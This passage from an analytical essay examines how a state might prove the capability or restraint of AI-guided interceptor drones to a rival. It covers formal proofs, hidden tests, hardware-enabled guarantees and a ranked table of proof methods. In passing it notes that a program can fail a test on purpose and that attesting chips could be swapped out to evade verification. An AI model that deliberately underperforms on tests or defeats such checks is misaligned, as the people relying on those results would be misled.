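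Faults can also lie in the software or hardware beneath the proved code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes tests of a file-compression program that had a proof in Lean, a widely used proof language. The tests found a memory error in the software that Lean itself runs on. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks all its other software. The flaw could have let a chip run unverified firmware, and the maintainers have since patched it. AI also found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that decides whether certain programs are safe to run. According to Help Net Security, the team behind FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving a model's output, does not guarantee that its paper, formal protocol and running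 code all match, and people have to compare them by hand.

A would also want to keep the code secret. In principle, it could give B a zero-knowledge proof that a valid machine-checked proof exists for a program with a certain fingerprint. No state has publicly tried this. B would still need to know that A's launch crews use the program with that fingerprint.

The guidance program itself is a neural network, and proofs about neural networks are much less advanced. In 2017 Stanford researchers proved some safety properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but each of its networks had only about 300 artificial neurons. Nobody can yet write a specification for "hits the drone in all weathers", because the specification would have to describe every image the camera might see.

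### Guarantees of restraint

B may attack because it fears A, in which case proof that A is stronger could alarm it. In the earlier worked example, B gained 100 from winning and lost 40 by fighting, so it attacked if its chance of winning was above 40 per cent. That assumed peace was worth nothing to B. Suppose B now sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, A will later start a war in which B would lose 100. Peace is then worth −20 to B. A's proven pass on a strong test cuts B's chance of winning to 29 per cent, which makes attacking worth −11. B attacks because −11 is better than −20.

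If A could reduce B's estimate of the risk of a later war from 20 per cent to 5, peace would be worth −5 to B and B would hold back. Without the test, though, B's chance of winning would still be 45 per cent and attacking would be worth +5, so in this example A needs both the test and the reassurance.

Hardware might provide such reassurance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a special processor that would make verifiable claims about an AI chip's past and future behaviour. A drone that understood concepts like offence and defence could be verifiably trained to refuse to attack, and its chip could attest to this. The report calls this one of its most speculative ideas and raises several problems. A chip that only verifies could stop doing so on the day war broke out. A chip that enforced the restriction would be better, but A might swap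 it for an unrestricted one, and B would have to inspect the inside of the drone to rule this out. The difference between attack and defence is also unclear when a defender strikes launch sites across the border.

Harack and colleagues also doubt that states could reliably verify rules on AI-enabled weapons. They rate the ability to do so as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort, though they think states could verify rules about computing in data centres within that time. Checks can also reveal too much. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a military which proves it isn't using one kind of weapon may reveal which kinds it is using.

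*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that states could also verify that the AI systems they are developing don't threaten each other's security. They would have to prove that a system can't do something, but a program can easily fail a test on purpose. States might find it simpler to give up particular weapons. *ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a privacy-preserving system for shrinking states' stockpiles of exploits, which are methods for breaking into software. A private comparison like the one in the millionaires' problem could show two states which exploits they both hold without revealing the rest.

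A state can show restraint without relying on software. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could assure rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. They distinguish costly signals, such as public promises that would damage a government's reputation if it broke them, from foreclosure guarantees, which make the threatening act difficult or impossible. A promise may not hold, because reputational damage may look trivial to a state that has become far more powerful, and the leaders who made the promise may change their minds or leave office. But Patell and Guest also argue that a rival that isn't sure it faces a threat needs much less reassurance.

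A could offer a foreclosure guarantee by building interceptors with batteries too small to carry them far past the border. It could fit bigger batteries later, but that would take time, and B might notice. B could check the battery on a crashed interceptor without A's help.

A restraint guarantee reassures more than it deters because it concerns what A would choose not to do. B could be certain that A's drones will never cross the border and still expect to take the province. If the chip sometimes made interceptors slower to attack a legitimate target, it would improve B's chances.

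### Ranking the candidates

The table ranks the possible proofs by how much they should deter B in this fictional case. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has tested most of these proofs on a real rival.

| Candidate | Status | Link to results in war | After the enemy responds | Staging | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces that survive a first strike | Exist; proof that they are hidden is an extrapolation | Strong, if B believes A would use them | Mostly holds | Hard: A must own and hide them | Little, if displays are brief |
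| Complete, signed combat record | Raw records exist; the rest is an extrapolation | Strong | Fades, but shows speed of recovery | Needs a war | Conditions in which the weapon fails |
| Live trial against B's drones | Secret versions exist; a shared one is an extrapolation | Fairly strong | Fades | Hard | Speeds and radar data, on both sides |
| Observed exercise | Exists | Moderate, if the mock enemy can win | Partly holds | Expensive but familiar | Tactics and habits |
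| Counted stocks and factories | Exists for missiles; an extrapolation for interceptors | Moderate | Holds until a new generation of weapons | Fairly easy | Scale, and possible targets |
| Machine-checked security proof | Exists for civilian software | Weak, unless B relies on hacking | Holds within its stated limits | Getting easier | Little |
| Hidden test written by B | Exists for civilian AI | Weak for one program | Covers only B's current ideas | Fairly easy, if both trust the chip | Little, if pass or fail |
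| Contest in an enclave | Proposed | Weak for one program | Covers only what B enters | Hard: needs an agreed simulator | Little, if B gets few attempts |
| Defence-only guarantee | Speculative proposal | Very weak; it reassures | Fails if A swaps the chip | Very hard | Design of the drone's controls |

The ability to retaliate ranks first because B can't easily adapt to avoid it. Its main weakness is that B may doubt A would use it, which is a serious problem when a border province is at stake. If B is confident that A would never risk its own cities over the province, the combat record ranks first instead, as it must for any state without long-range weapons.

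Combat records, live trials and exercises rank above weapon counts because they involve the people who would do the fighting. Ranking them this way depends heavily on a few wars in which counts misled forecasters, and historians may have picked those wars because the forecasts failed. Against an unskilled enemy, or in a long war of attrition, numbers could matter more than skill, and then A should show B its warehouses before inviting it to an exercise. A could also do both, since B could multiply the count by the success rate from live firings to get an estimate that neither provides alone.

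Placing the security proof above the tests is the least certain part of this ranking. A poor guidance program would cut the share of drones that A destroys from 27 to 17 per cent, while a successful attack on the data link would cut it to zero, so ruling out such an attack should matter more. But the proof rules out only one kind of break-in, and B may never have counted on hacking. If B's engineers were convinced that A's guidance program was useless, a test they wrote themselves would change more minds than the proof would.

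The tests would also matter more if software took over more of the fighting. A contest between two programs that each command a whole army of robots would test much of what a military exercise tests now, although states would find it even harder to agree on the simulator.
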